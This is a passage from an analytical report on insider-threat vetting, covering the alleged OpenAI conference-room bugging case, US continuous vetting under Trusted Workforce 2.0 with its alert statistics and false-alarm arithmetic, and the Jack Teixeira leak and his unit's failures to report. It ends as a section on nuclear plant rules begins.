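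In October, prosecutors called Alfozan's conduct a possible danger to national security. In mid-November they told the court that they knew of no evidence that he had engaged in espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted as a foreign agent, according to the Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*. According to his lawyer's motion for release, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), prosecutors made a slightly narrower admission, that they had found "no new evidence" for the theories about trade secrets and Saudi Arabia.

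On 23 November, prosecutors said Alfozan's personal computer held hundreds of audio files, including dozens of recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI throughout September, many of them about what "may be trade secrets". They said he had sorted the files by date, renamed them by content, and apparently uploaded some to Dropbox. His phone held a photograph of a confidential document about a partnership with another company. The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* reports these details and his denial that he was stealing secrets for Saudi Arabia. His lawyer told the court that he "has no special or covert ties to the Saudi government".

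Magistrate Judge Alex Tse refused bail in October, when the Saudi consulate offered to pay whatever bond he set. On 24 November he released Alfozan on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor and a curfew, saying "there is no spy story that we are talking about right now". The next day, prosecutors asked a federal judge to revoke the release, arguing that Alfozan's connections to Saudi Arabia gave him a reason to flee. The court was due to hear the request on 3 December, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*. The trial is set for 20 January 2027, but the defence plans to ask for a later date.

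The search of the conference room found a device behind the television only two days after someone installed it. But OpenAI recovered no files from the device's memory card, and prosecutors say the recordings on Alfozan's computer span the whole of September. If they are right, he had been recording by some other means for weeks before the search.

### What checks could have found

Google would have learned very little about Ding from an ordinary hiring check. The Chinese company offered him a job three years after he joined Google, and the sources on his case mention no earlier dishonesty. Abouammo would have passed a criminal record search too. In 2019, after the FBI had searched his home and charged him, a judge remarked that he had never been convicted of anything.

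Alfozan's case is less clear. He had no criminal record, but prosecutors date his correspondence with royalty to "throughout 2025", and he didn't join OpenAI until July of that year. If that phrase is literal, the messages began before OpenAI hired him, and a question about foreign contacts during the application could have uncovered them. He is also listed as a venture partner at RAED Ventures, an investment firm in Riyadh. The Los Angeles Times found from announcements on the firm's website that he joined it at about the same time a Saudi prince became a partner. Anyone who searched for his name after those announcements could have found the connection in a few minutes.

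It is much harder to say what OpenAI should have concluded. Alfozan discussed his hope of eventually returning to Saudi Arabia on a podcast, which would be odd for someone hiding his loyalties. His lawyers say he had travelled there and back 20 times in five years, but many engineers who have emigrated visit home and keep up with people in business or government. As with debt among the PERSEREC spies, the missing figure is how many honest employees have similar contacts. Without it, an employer that treated every such contact as a warning would mostly suspect people because of where they were born. One of Alfozan's lawyers has asked the public not to suspect his client for that reason.

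**Record alerts** would probably have done no better. Nothing in the three cases points to an arrest, an unpaid loan or a court judgment before the alleged misconduct. The payments Abouammo allegedly received would have made him look more solvent, as the Soviet money did for Ames. An alert based on searches of company registers for employees' names might have flagged Ding, who founded one company and allegedly owned a fifth of another. But both companies were in China, and an American background check might not have covered Chinese registers unless the employer asked.

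Repeating a full investigation every five years would have been too slow for all of them. Ding's first repeat would have come due in 2024, after he had resigned. The Twitter employees' would have come due in 2018, about three years after the alleged lookups, and Alfozan's in 2030. The companies had not promised such reviews, but these dates show how poorly a five-year schedule suits an industry where people change jobs often.

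RAND suggests screening staff with weight access every six months. On that schedule, Ding would have had at least one review, and probably two, during the roughly 11 months in which he was copying files. He was in China for 147 days of that time, so there would have been about a four in five chance of a review while he was away. A reviewer who asked to meet him in person, or asked his manager where he was, would have had a reason to investigate. Alfozan would have had reviews in about January and July 2026, before the recordings that prosecutors have described.

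A review every six months still works only if the reviewer asks a useful question and gets a true answer. Ding did not tell Google about either Chinese company, which prosecutors alleged broke his employment agreement and the code of conduct he had signed. He might also have lied to a reviewer. Alfozan could have said truthfully that a friend was urging him to take a job in Riyadh, and that he might go once his shares vested. Many employees at AI companies stay until their shares vest and then leave, so his answer might justify a conversation about what he would work on before leaving, but would hardly justify an investigation.

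The companies' own systems held better evidence than any outside record. Google logged file transfers, Twitter could in principle have counted how many accounts each employee opened, and OpenAI had Alfozan's questions about meeting rooms and Saudi visitors. At the time, these traces were mixed in with the searches and transfers of thousands of colleagues, so they were less obvious than they look in hindsight. An engineer may also have a good reason to ask where the executives meet. Counting account lookups is easier to defend than judging the content of questions, because the employer can set a limit in advance and apply it to everyone.

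On their own, Ding's badge scans made him look present. If he was also using his work laptop in China, a program that compared badge scans with the location of network connections could have flagged the contradiction on 4 December, the first day in the indictment's list. The program would not need information about his nationality, debts or friends. It would also produce false alarms, since people lend badges for trivial reasons and private networks can disguise a laptop's location.

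The Google intern who scanned Ding's badge knew that he was travelling and wanted to appear to be in the office. The intern may not have realised how serious that was, or may not have felt able to refuse an experienced engineer. Google learned the reason for the scans when it asked, after it had seen the footage.

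## Trusted Workforce 2.0, the US government's continuous vetting

The US government runs automated record checks on nearly four million people who already work for it or its contractors. These checks, called continuous vetting, are part of Trusted Workforce 2.0, a reform of federal background checks that began in 2018. The Performance Accountability Council, a group of senior officials who answer to the president, directs the reform. Its published figures are probably the best public evidence on how many alerts such checks produce and how much work follows.

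### Why the old reinvestigations ended

Periodic reinvestigations competed with checks on new recruits for the same investigators. In 2015 hackers broke into the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which then carried out most federal investigations. They compromised the vetting files of more than 22 million people, according to *Personnel Vetting* (Czyz, 2026). Czyz directs defence audits at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress. The files covered debts, illnesses and foreign relatives, the information a foreign recruiter would want.

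The breach also cut OPM's capacity to investigate. By 2018 OPM had about 725,000 open cases, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Transition Report* (2025). A Top Secret clearance took 411 days and a Secret one 173. By early 2021 the government had reduced the backlog to under 200,000 cases and the waits to 141 and 74 days. Dropping reinvestigations would save investigators' time even if the reinvestigations had worked well, but the council also cites security, because staff could behave badly for years before their agency found out.

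The best known example is the Washington Navy Yard shooting of 16 September 2013, in which Aaron Alexis, who worked for a Navy subcontractor, killed 12 people. He had held a Secret clearance since 2008, and the ten-year cycle didn't require another investigation until about 2018. Police had arrested him in 2008 for disorderly conduct and in 2010 after he fired a gun in his flat. About six weeks before the shooting, he told police in Rhode Island that he was hearing voices.

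The shooting only partly supports the case for automated checks, though it became a standard argument for them. Alerts would probably have brought both arrests to the officials responsible for his clearance. But his Navy superiors already knew about the 2010 arrest, and his employer had briefly taken him off work in August 2013 because of his behaviour. Neither told those officials. The police in Rhode Island did not arrest him, so a search of criminal records would not have revealed the voices.

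### Legal basis and consent

Executive Order 13467, which President George W. Bush signed in 2008 and later presidents amended, created the council. It also makes the Director of National Intelligence the Security Executive Agent, the official who sets vetting policy for people with access to secrets. Three of the director's directives matter most here:

- Security Executive Agent Directive 3 lists what cleared staff must report about themselves and their colleagues.
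- Directive 4 contains the adjudicative guidelines, the 13 headings under which officials judge whether someone should hold a clearance.
- Directive 6 sets the rules for automated checks between investigations.

The older Executive Order 12968 still requires periodic reinvestigations, and since 2017 it has also required continuous evaluation. *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, Jones's article for cleared job seekers, explains how reinvestigations could end without the order being repealed. In 2020 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and OPM told agencies that staff in a suitable continuous vetting programme would count as meeting the reinvestigation requirement. Jones relies on a fact sheet about that instruction, not on the instruction itself.

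Staff consent to vetting by signing a release in Standard Form 86, the security clearance questionnaire, which a new Personnel Vetting Questionnaire is gradually replacing. The release lets investigators collect information from employers, schools, police and credit bureaus, both for the first investigation and for ongoing evaluation. Anyone may refuse to sign, but the government will not then grant or continue the clearance, so few people whose jobs depend on one can freely refuse.

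### The records and Rap Back

Continuous vetting combines automated searches, information from the person's own agency, and extra checks at set times or after particular events. Jones notes that published accounts disagree on exactly which records are included. The core of the list is the seven categories from the earlier continuous evaluation programme.

| Category | What a search might find |
|---|---|
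| Eligibility | Another agency's decision to suspend or refuse a clearance |
| Terrorism | A match with a government terrorism record |
| Criminal activity | An arrest, charge or warrant |
| Foreign travel | A border crossing the person did not report |
| Suspicious financial activity | A bank's report to the Treasury about large cash deposits |
| Credit | Missed payments or a debt in collection |
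| Public and commercial records | A bankruptcy or a court judgment |

Bank reports like these might have raised a question about Aldrich Ames in 1985 or 1986. None of the seven kinds of record would normally reveal a private loan, a secret friendship or a growing grievance.

Arrests reach the system through Rap Back, short for Record of Arrest and Prosecution Back, an FBI service. An ordinary criminal record search gives an employer only what was on file that day. Under Rap Back, the FBI keeps the employee's fingerprints and compares them with prints that police later take from suspects and submit. If there is a match, the FBI notifies the employee's vetting agency. Using fingerprints avoids most of the errors of matching names, but Rap Back can't detect a case in which police issue a summons without taking prints.

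In February, DCSA (2026) announced that it would begin enrolling more contractor staff in Rap Back on 1 April, starting with people whose fingerprints it had held since May 2018. People whose prints the FBI has held since June 2010 come next. DCSA has set no date for people without prints on file, and their employers may have to pay for fingerprinting. Each contractor must give its cleared employees the FBI's notice about the service, but the employees do not have to sign it.

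### One arrest, from the police station to an appeal

Suppose police arrest an engineer at a contractor for drunk driving. She has a Secret clearance and is enrolled in Rap Back. The police take her fingerprints, the FBI's system matches them to the prints on file, and DCSA receives an alert.

A DCSA analyst checks that the record belongs to the engineer. Her fingerprints confirm the match here, but a court judgment against someone with a common name would take more work to verify. The analyst also checks whether she or her employer has already reported the arrest, and whether it matters under the adjudicative guidelines. It does, because alcohol and criminal conduct each have their own guideline.

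DCSA then gathers the facts. It may obtain the court papers and ask the engineer for an explanation, often through her company's security officer. If the matter is serious or the papers leave doubts, investigators can interview her and people who know her.

An adjudicator decides how the facts affect the engineer's clearance. Directive 4 requires the adjudicator to judge the whole person, including how serious and recent the conduct was, how likely it is to happen again, and whether the person has changed. The engineer would usually keep her clearance after a single arrest that she reported promptly, but she might lose it after a third arrest in two years that she had hidden, partly because dishonesty counts against her separately.

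If the adjudicator still has serious doubts, the government sends her a statement of reasons. As a contractor's employee, she has 20 days to answer and can request a hearing before an administrative judge at the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals. If she loses, she can appeal to the office's appeal board. Federal employees and members of the armed forces have a different appeal procedure.

The government can suspend her access while the case is open, so she might spend months away from classified work before a judge hears her side.

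### What staff must still report

With continuous vetting in place, Directive 3 still requires everyone with a clearance to report planned private travel abroad, contact with a suspected foreign intelligence service, and close, continuing relationships with foreign nationals. They must also report arrests, bankruptcy, any debt more than 120 days overdue, and attempts to pressure them or obtain secrets from them.

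The list is longer for people with Top Secret clearances. It includes marriage, a foreign roommate, foreign property or bank accounts, and any unusual gain of $10,000 or more, such as an inheritance. It also includes direct involvement in a foreign business, which Linwei Ding hid from Google.

Directive 3 also requires staff to report signs in colleagues such as unexplained wealth, heavy drinking or a refusal to follow security rules. DCSA (2026) guidance on insider threats applies a similar duty to contractors and their cleared employees.

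### Progress by the summer of 2026

The Performance Accountability Council reports progress by fiscal quarter. Its latest figures cover April to June 2026, the third quarter of fiscal 2026. The table also includes figures from its earlier report. Public trust staff hold posts in which misconduct could damage confidence in the government but not national security.

| Quarter | Reinvestigations scheduled | Share of all vetted staff enrolled | Share of public trust staff enrolled |
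|---|---|---|---|
| January to March 2025 | 7,716 | 70% | 6% |
| April to June 2025 | 2,811 | 70% | 10% |
| July to September 2025 | 1,364 | 72% | 27% |
| October to December 2025 | 337 | 74% | 34% |
| January to March 2026 | 100 | 74% | 35% |
| April to June 2026 | 73 | 78% | 54% |

The government finished enrolling its national security workforce in continuous vetting by the end of 2022, so the people not yet enrolled have less sensitive jobs. The council had hoped to enrol all public trust staff by September 2025. It now expects to enrol most of them by the end of 2026, start enrolling low-risk staff in the summer of 2027, and have everyone enrolled by September 2028.

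In September 2026 a DCSA official said that about 948,000 contractor employees were in continuous vetting, roughly a quarter of everyone enrolled, according to Jamison. That implies a total of about 3.8 million.

A person can be enrolled without every check running. In GAO's *Federal Workforce* (2025), the director of DCSA confirmed that some people counted as enrolled were not yet under continuous vetting. The service has stages, and later stages cover more sources. National security staff are at stage 1.5, and the Performance Accountability Council does not expect to move them to stage 2.0 until fiscal 2028.

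The council cites these delays in improving continuous vetting as a reason for rating its own work on managing risk "Poor", the second lowest of five grades. The rating was "Fair" at the end of 2025. The council defines "Poor" as falling significantly short of targets or milestones, so the rating reflects how the programme is being delivered and gives little indication of whether the checks already running catch dangerous people.

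The fall to 73 scheduled reinvestigations also overstates the labour saved, because an alert can require its own investigation. The number of alert investigations waiting at DCSA rose from 9,000 to 27,000 between April and June. DCSA's total inventory of open investigations rose to more than 152,000, from about 101,000 in the previous quarter according to the council's supplemental figures. If the two totals count the same kinds of case, follow-up on alerts accounts for about a third of the growth. The council attributes the rest to more requests from the military and other agencies.

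The council's main report gives the new total as 121,000, with no explanation of the difference. The gap is close to the number of alert investigations, so the lower figure may leave them out. Either way, the government has replaced some scheduled investigations with investigations of people about whom it has a specific question. That is probably a better use of investigators, but the new investigations also take up their time.

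### The five-yearly form for contractors

Contractor staff no longer have periodic reinvestigations, but they must fill in the questionnaire again and sign new releases every five years. DCSA's *Changes to the Five-Year Update Criteria* (2026), dated 22 April and announced in May, applies this to every level of clearance. Holders of Secret clearances now fill in the form twice as often as before, because their reinvestigations took place every ten years.

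Most of this predates 2026. DCSA's *Industry Continuous Vetting Guidance* had already ended reinvestigations for contractors and required a form every five years. The main change in 2026 is that the five years run from the last questionnaire instead of from enrolment.

The form lets the government ask about things that no database holds, such as a new foreign partner. It also keeps addresses and other details current, which makes automated matches more reliable and helps DCSA contact people whose records set off alerts. According to Jamison, the agency has had trouble reaching some of them. The form depends on honesty, however, and without a full investigation the government might not interview neighbours.

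### A computer system seven years late

Much of the delay comes from the National Background Investigation Services (NBIS), the computer system meant to support the whole vetting process. The Department of Defense began developing it in 2016 and expected to finish in 2019. DCSA missed several later deadlines and paused the project in 2024 to replan it. Czyz reports that the department now aims to complete development by the end of fiscal 2027, more than seven years after the original target, and to modernise old systems instead of building everything from scratch.

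The department spent $2.4 billion on NBIS and the older systems up to fiscal 2024 and expects to spend another $2.2 billion by 2031. GAO found the new cost estimate reliable but the schedule unreliable, because DCSA had not identified which tasks would delay the finish or analyzed the risks as a whole. DCSA officials replied that such methods did not suit how they developed software. Between April 2025 and January 2026, the council postponed at least 46 percent of the milestones that depend on NBIS.

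Continuous vetting runs on the older systems in the meantime. A third of the agencies that GAO surveyed said the NBIS delays had disrupted the introduction of continuous vetting. Still, at least 31 of the 45 agencies credited automated checks with benefits such as lower risk or lower costs. But an estimated 35 percent of contractors had at least some difficulty getting information about investigations that followed alerts. These surveys measure the experience of people who run vetting programmes, few of whom would know whether a spy had gone undetected.

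A private company checking a few hundred people would need a way to keep their details current, send alerts to the right reviewer and record the outcome. The government has found these tasks difficult, but the company would not need a system on the scale of NBIS.

### What the alert figures measure

Continuous vetting produces about 1.13 new actionable alerts a quarter for every 100 people enrolled, according to the Performance Accountability Council. "New" means that no one, including the employee, had already reported the matter. This comes to about 4.5 alerts per 100 people a year, though one person may account for several.

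Czyz cites a rise from about 30,000 alerts a quarter in fiscal 2023 to more than 100,000 by the third quarter of fiscal 2025. New enrolment explains little of this rise, because national security staff were already in the programme and only a tenth of public trust staff had joined by then. Additional data sources may explain part of it.

The council's chart of later alerts has no numbers, so Jones measured the bars. By that estimate, new actionable alerts peaked at about 125,000 in the summer of 2025, then dropped to about 50,000 a quarter. The council has not explained the drop. It could reflect better filtering, changes in the data or something else, but it seems unlikely that the behavior of cleared staff improved that much so suddenly.

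Agencies also count alerts differently. According to Jamison, the Department of Homeland Security handled more than 500,000 in one quarter. That is several times the government-wide figures above, presumably because the department counts results that other agencies filter out first. It classed 92 percent of the alerts as low risk, 6 percent as medium and 2 percent, or about 10,000, as high.

The council's reports do not give the share of alerts that prove valid, or the share that end in the loss of a clearance. DCSA's 2021 count of 44,000 valid alerts leaves out the invalid ones, so it cannot be used to calculate the first share. GAO also examined data from seven agencies for one quarter of fiscal 2024 and found 86 percent of the continuous vetting data inaccurate or incomplete.

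According to the Performance Accountability Council, DCSA estimates that it discovers problems three years sooner than under the old cycle for high-risk positions, which include those with Top Secret clearances, and seven years sooner for moderate-risk positions, which include those with Secret clearances. These estimates have barely changed since 2021.

Seven years is longer than the average wait of five years that a ten-year cycle would produce, possibly because many people with Secret clearances are young and early in their first cycle. Some of them would have left government work before any reinvestigation, so the old system would never have found their problem. For others, a manager or colleague might have reported it within weeks. The seven years is therefore the time until the next scheduled reinvestigation, and the real gain for a particular person could be larger or smaller.

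Finding a record earlier also does not prove that espionage was prevented, since most people with an arrest or an unpaid debt would never have sold a secret. To show prevention, the government would need cases in which an alert exposed spying or stopped someone on the way to it, and some estimate of what would have happened without the alert. Comparing enrolled and unenrolled staff would give better evidence, but this is no longer possible for national security staff because all of them are enrolled. Some of the worst cases leave few records to find, as with Jack Teixeira, the Air National Guardsman who posted classified documents online.

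Early discovery can still be useful, since an agency can act on a warrant for a violent crime whether or not the employee is a spy.

### About 100 false alarms for 1.6 real cases

Because espionage is rare, an alert is only limited evidence that someone is a threat. All the numbers in this example are invented. An organisation has 2,000 staff with sensitive access, and two of them are preparing to misuse it. In a year, its checks raise an alert on 80 percent of people who are a threat and 5 percent of everyone else.

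On average, the checks catch 2 × 0.80 = 1.6 of the real cases. They also flag 1,998 × 0.05 = 99.9 people who are no threat, or about 100. The chance that any one alert concerns a real case is therefore

1.6 ÷ (1.6 + 99.9) = 1.6 percent,

or about one in 63. A manager who heard that the checks were "80 percent accurate" might expect most of the people they flag to be guilty. In fact, more than 98 percent would be innocent.

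A "false alarm" here is an alert about someone who poses no threat, even if the record behind it is correct and the person really did miss the payments or get arrested. Better name matching would therefore remove only some of the 100 false alarms. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5 percent to 1 percent would help more, but even if the checks still caught 80 percent of real cases, there would be about 20 false alarms for every 1.6 true ones.

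The invented 5 percent is close to the actual rate of new alerts. At the council's rate of 1.13 per 100 people a quarter, 2,000 staff would generate about 90 alerts a year. The 80 percent is much more generous, because many of the spies in the PERSEREC database had no reported debt trouble, and a loyal supporter of a foreign state might never set off an alert.

How often the checks run also matters. If each monthly check flagged a new random 5 percent of innocent staff, the organisation would have about 1,200 false alarms a year, and an innocent employee would have a 46 percent chance of at least one. Real alerts are not random in this way, since the same debt should not count as new every month. But an employer buying monthly checks still needs to ask whether a supplier's error rate is per month or per year.

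Human review makes the numbers manageable. Suppose an analyst spends two hours on each alert and clears 90 percent of the innocent people, but wrongly clears 10 percent of the real cases. Everyone else then gets a full 40-hour investigation.

| | Real cases | Innocent staff | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff with access | 2 | 1,998 | |
| Flagged by the checks | 1.6 | 99.9 | |
| Left after the two-hour review | 1.44 | 10 | 203 |
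| Left for full investigation | 1.44 | 10 | 457 |

The total is 660 hours, compared with 4,060 hours for investigating all 101.5 alerts in full. The short review raises the share of real cases among the people still under investigation from one in 63 to about one in eight, which is a much better reason to interview someone's friends. However, the analyst also clears another 0.16 real cases on average by mistake.

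The saving depends on reviewing alerts both quickly and well. An analyst who has closed 60 harmless alerts in a row may close the next one without reading it properly. DCSA plans to direct adjudicators' work by risk and give them decision-support tools, which should leave more time for difficult cases. It could also mean nobody looks closely at a case the software wrongly ranks as low risk.

Jamison reports that LaToya Coleman, a security executive at the contractor MANTECH, told a government advisory committee in September that unresolved alerts had also kept some employees from moving to new positions or programmes. She asked DCSA to publish expected processing times and involve company security officers in resolving alerts. If the organisation in the example took 13 days to review each alert, the Department of Homeland Security's average, and suspended access during the review, its innocent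 staff would lose a total of about 1,300 days of access a year. If it left access in place during the review, a real thief would have 13 days to copy files.

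## Jack Teixeira and the warnings that record checks do not supply

Jack Teixeira maintained communications systems for an intelligence unit of the Massachusetts Air National Guard. From early 2022 until April 2023, he shared classified information, much of it about the war in Ukraine, on Discord, a chat service popular with gamers. He pleaded guilty in March 2024 to six counts of unlawfully keeping and passing on national defence information, and a federal judge later sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

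Teixeira's colleagues had noticed at least four times that he was taking an interest in intelligence he did not need for his job. These incidents did not appear in any court file or credit report, so they would be hard to detect through continuous vetting.

### What officials knew when they cleared him

In March 2018, when Teixeira was 16, his high school suspended him after a classmate heard him talking about Molotov cocktails, guns at the school and racial threats. He said he had been discussing a video game. The local police refused him a firearms card because of the remarks. In a later application he cited his position of trust with the government, and the police eventually gave him the card. Prosecutors described all this in April 2023, when they asked a court to keep him in custody.

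Bertrand, Lyngaas and colleagues report in *Accused Pentagon leaker’s violent rhetoric raises fresh questions about top secret vetting* that the Pentagon granted Jack Teixeira a Top Secret clearance in 2021 despite several red flags. The people who made the decision knew about at least some of his past. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Results of Investigation into A1C Texiera’s Unit following unauthorized disclosure*, the clearance process had identified potential security concerns, but nobody told his unit about them. The unit might have acted sooner on later warnings if it had known.

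It is less clear that the adjudicator should have refused him. He had made the remarks about three years earlier, as a boy, and his explanation was not absurd. Refusing him would have prevented the leak, but largely by luck, because the remarks suggested possible violence and he went on to show secret documents to online friends.

Continuous vetting does not correct this kind of decision, because the school suspension was old and already on file.

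### What his colleagues saw

The Air Force's inspector general investigated how the unit had handled Teixeira, separately from the criminal case. The U.S. Air Force (2023) published the report in December. Prosecutors had already filed three of the unit's internal memos in court in May, and Task & Purpose and Good Morning America quoted them at length. The sequence below comes from the report and the memos.

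| Date | What colleagues noticed | What the unit did |
|---|---|---|
| July or August 2022 | He was viewing intelligence on Top Secret websites | Someone told his supervisor, but nobody wrote it down |
| 15 September 2022 | He was viewing intelligence again, and put a handwritten note about it in his pocket | Told him to shred the note, stop taking notes and stop researching what he did not need to know; wrote a memo |
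| Late October 2022 | He asked very specific questions at an intelligence briefing | Repeated the order, offered him the chance to explore retraining, which he declined, and wrote a second memo |
| 30 January 2023 | He was viewing intelligence unrelated to his job | Wrote a third memo, dated 4 February |

Nobody checked what the September note said or whether he really shredded it. He kept his access throughout.

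Teixeira's job made his behaviour harder to judge, because a technician who maintains a classified network needs access to it but seldom needs to read what is on it. Under the "need to know" rule, a clearance alone does not entitle anyone to a particular secret. But his unit encouraged support staff to attend weekly intelligence briefings so that they would understand why their work mattered. The inspector general found that the briefings gave them more secret information than they needed and made it less clear when to question a colleague's need to know.

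The warnings did not stop Teixeira. On 6 December 2022 he wrote that he was "breaking a ton of UD regs", meaning the rules on unauthorised disclosure, according to court filings quoted in The Debrief's *A Counterintelligence Nightmare*. He had at first typed out the contents of documents, but around January 2023 he began taking documents home and photographing them. A member of his chat group told the FBI that Teixeira had become worried that someone would catch him copying text at work. If so, the warnings may have made him more careful without removing the access he needed to continue.

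### How the FBI found him

Investigators traced Teixeira through Discord, not through his unit's memos. Members of his small Discord group reposted some of the documents elsewhere, and in early April 2023 these reached larger sites and the newspapers. The FBI interviewed a member of the group on 10 April. Discord then supplied billing records with Teixeira's name and address, and agents arrested him on 13 April.

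Once the FBI suspected Teixeira, government computer logs supported the case. They showed that he had opened one of the documents about a day before another user reposted its contents, and that he had searched classified reporting for the word "leak" on 6 April, the day the leak became front-page news. In July 2022, at about the time a colleague first saw him reading intelligence, he had used a government computer to search for two mass shootings, using the terms "Uvalde" and "Las Vegas shooting". A network technician would have had little reason to run those searches. The logs held evidence months before anyone used it, as did Google's logs of Linwei Ding's uploads.

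### Whether continuous vetting raised an alert

Teixeira was probably enrolled in continuous vetting. The Defense Department announced in October 2021 that it had enrolled everyone in the department with a clearance, and he had received his earlier that year. But officials do not seem to have confirmed his enrolment or mentioned any alert about him. Even if he was enrolled, some of the checks may not have been running for him, because enrolment does not always include every check.

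If they had been, the system would probably still have produced no alerts, even working as its designers intended. Police did not arrest him between 2021 and April 2023. He gave the documents away, so there were no unexplained deposits for a bank to report. Nothing in the public account suggests a bankruptcy, a court judgment or a suspicious border crossing either.

More data sources would not fully solve this problem. Courts, banks and police forces create records for their own purposes, with names and dates that a computer can match to a list of employees. Teixeira's colleagues could tell that what he was viewing was odd only because they knew his job, since the same web page would have been normal for an intelligence analyst. Someone had to notice this, write it down and send it to an official with the power to act.

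Continuous vetting can take in reports from a person's own agency, so the September memo could in principle have triggered a review, but only if somebody sent it. In May 2023 CNN reported that it was unclear where the memos had gone or who had seen them. A service member who handles intelligence told CNN that the memos read as if Teixeira's leaders were building a disciplinary case against him.

### Why the unit kept it to itself

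WBUR's *Air Force disciplines 15 in connection to Teixeira case* (2023) describes the inspector general's conclusion that several officials intentionally failed to take the required action. A few members of the unit had a fairly complete picture of what Teixeira was doing but held back the details because they feared that security officials might overreact.

The investigation found that Teixeira's supervisors did not know he was posting classified material, according to CBS News' *Air Force watchdog finds alleged Pentagon leaker Jack Teixeira's unit "failed"*. They saw a curious young airman who had broken a rule, and they feared a full report might end his career. That fear had some basis, since the government can suspend someone's access for months before deciding whether there is a problem. Still, the rules required them to report him, and they had already seen him ignore an order.

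The inspector general estimated that reporting Teixeira would have shortened the disclosures by several months, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF Report Faults Lax Security Culture in Unit of Airman*. The dates support this, since if he had lost his access on 15 September 2022, the leak would have ended almost seven months before his arrest, and before he began photographing documents at home. Reporting would not have prevented his earlier disclosures, which began in early 2022, about half a year before the first sighting.

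The unit could also have taken steps short of ending his career. His commanders could have limited what his account could open while they asked questions, or had someone join him on night shifts, when staff sometimes worked alone. Colleagues who expect a measured response have less reason to keep quiet. Nuclear plants go further and have formal programmes that train supervisors to watch for changes in behaviour.

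### Discipline and new controls

The Air Force disciplined 15 people, from sergeants to colonels, for dereliction of duty, according to MPR News' *Air National Guard disciplines 15 members in wake of Discord intel leak* (2023). It removed Colonel Sean Riley from command of the wing, and Colonel Enrique Dovalo, who commanded the intelligence group within it, received administrative action. Other penalties included non-judicial punishment, which commanders can impose without a court-martial. The Air Force also took the intelligence group off its mission, and other organisations were still doing its work in December 2023.

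The inspector general finished his investigation in August. The Air Force sent the findings to Congress and published them on 11 December, after learning that the Washington Post was about to run a series on the leak, according to The Day's *Air Force disciplines 15 people in Discord leaks investigation*.

Punishing people who stayed silent gives others a reason to speak up. But a commander who has seen a whole group lose its mission over one airman might become more reluctant to admit to a problem. The discipline also does not address the original worry, which was that a report would damage the colleague it concerned.

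Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered a wider review in April 2023, and the department published a summary in July. The review concluded that most people with access to secrets were trustworthy and that no single point of failure explained the leak. Its instructions covered both reporting and access:

- Every part of the department had to assign its cleared staff to a security office, so that someone was responsible for each person's file.
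- Managers had to confirm that staff with access to the most sensitive intelligence still needed it.
- Offices had to appoint control officers to keep track of Top Secret material.
- The department would plan for systems to detect phones and other electronic devices in secure rooms.
- A new joint office would oversee insider threat work, including the monitoring of what users do on the department's networks.

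Several of these measures address weaknesses in Teixeira's unit, where nobody monitored what staff printed. Phone detectors would have helped less, because he photographed documents at home. Better tracking of printed copies would have been more useful, as would an automatic warning when a technician opened hundreds of intelligence reports. None of the measures depends on record checks finding more arrests or debts.

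### Whether the government should read what cleared staff post

Teixeira spent much of his time online, and many people's first reaction was that someone should have been looking there. A commentary in The Cipher Brief argued that the central flaw in American vetting was its failure to assess risk with the right data sources at scale. Raw Story argued that the system struggles to weed out extremists even when there are warning signs online.

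The government could already look at some of this under Security Executive Agent Directive 5, issued in 2016, which lets agencies collect publicly available social media posts when they vet someone for a clearance. Agencies may not demand passwords, make a person log in to a private account, or use a false identity to get around privacy settings, and they must confirm that a post belongs to the person they are vetting. The directive does not require these searches, and the seven categories of automated checks do not include social media.

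Teixeira's main Discord group was small and invitation-only, so a search of public posts would have missed it. But the New York Times reported in April 2023 that an account matching his had also posted secret information in a group of about 600 people, which was listed publicly on a YouTube channel. A monitor might have got into that group, but would have had to connect a gamer's nickname to an airman in Massachusetts and then pick out his messages from the other chatter. Some of his early posts were typed summaries without classification markings, which are easy to mistake for boasting or invention.

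Civil-liberties groups also object more generally to government monitoring of social media. The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, has argued that officials misread jokes and slang, that monitoring burdens minorities disproportionately, and that people say less when they know the government is reading. Monitoring cleared staff would also capture information about friends and relatives who never agreed to it. A reviewer looking for "extremism" has to decide which political opinions count as extreme. Congress recognised a similar danger in the Privacy Act of 1974, which restricts federal records of how people use their right to free speech unless the records are authorised by law or by the person concerned, or fall within authorised law enforcement.

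Supporters of monitoring can reply that cleared staff sign a release covering public social media, and that nobody has a right to a security clearance, as the Supreme Court held in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Reading public posts is also less intrusive than interviewing neighbours, which cleared staff have long accepted. This is a fair defence of checking public posts for threats or leaked secrets, but a weak one for entering private groups, where most of the other members have not signed a release. However, monitoring only public posts would have missed the group where Teixeira was most active.

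The number of cleared people makes the task harder. If software wrongly flagged one in a thousand of them each year, the department would have about 3,600 innocent people to review. In each case, reviewers would have to decide what somebody meant by a joke, which is much harder than confirming that a debt exists.

Searching for the documents themselves would intrude less. In April 2023 NBC News reported that the Biden administration was considering wider monitoring of social media and chat rooms, after intelligence agencies failed for weeks to notice that the documents were circulating. A program that searches public sites for classification markings doesn't need a list of employees or information about their politics. It would have come too late to prevent the leak and would have missed the typed summaries, but it might have found the photographs before the newspapers did.

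## Nuclear power plants, where private staff are reassessed by law

Teixeira's colleagues saw him reading intelligence he did not need, but nobody who could remove his access received a full account. At American nuclear power plants, federal rules require everyone with access to report worrying behaviour in colleagues, and a designated official must act on the reports. Most of these plants belong to private companies, which must reassess staff for as long as they have access, even though few of them need a security clearance. The plants are therefore probably the closest existing model for reassessing staff at AI companies.

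The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses civilian reactors, has two relevant sets of rules in title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Section 73.56 covers whether staff are trustworthy and reliable. Part 26 covers whether they are fit for duty, including rules on drugs, alcohol and fatigue. The commission put more emphasis on vetting after the attacks of 11 September 2001, as the NRC's *Access Authorization* recounts, and ordered changes in January 2003. The present section 73.56 comes largely from the NRC's *Power Reactor Security Requirements* (2009).

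### Who needs authorisation

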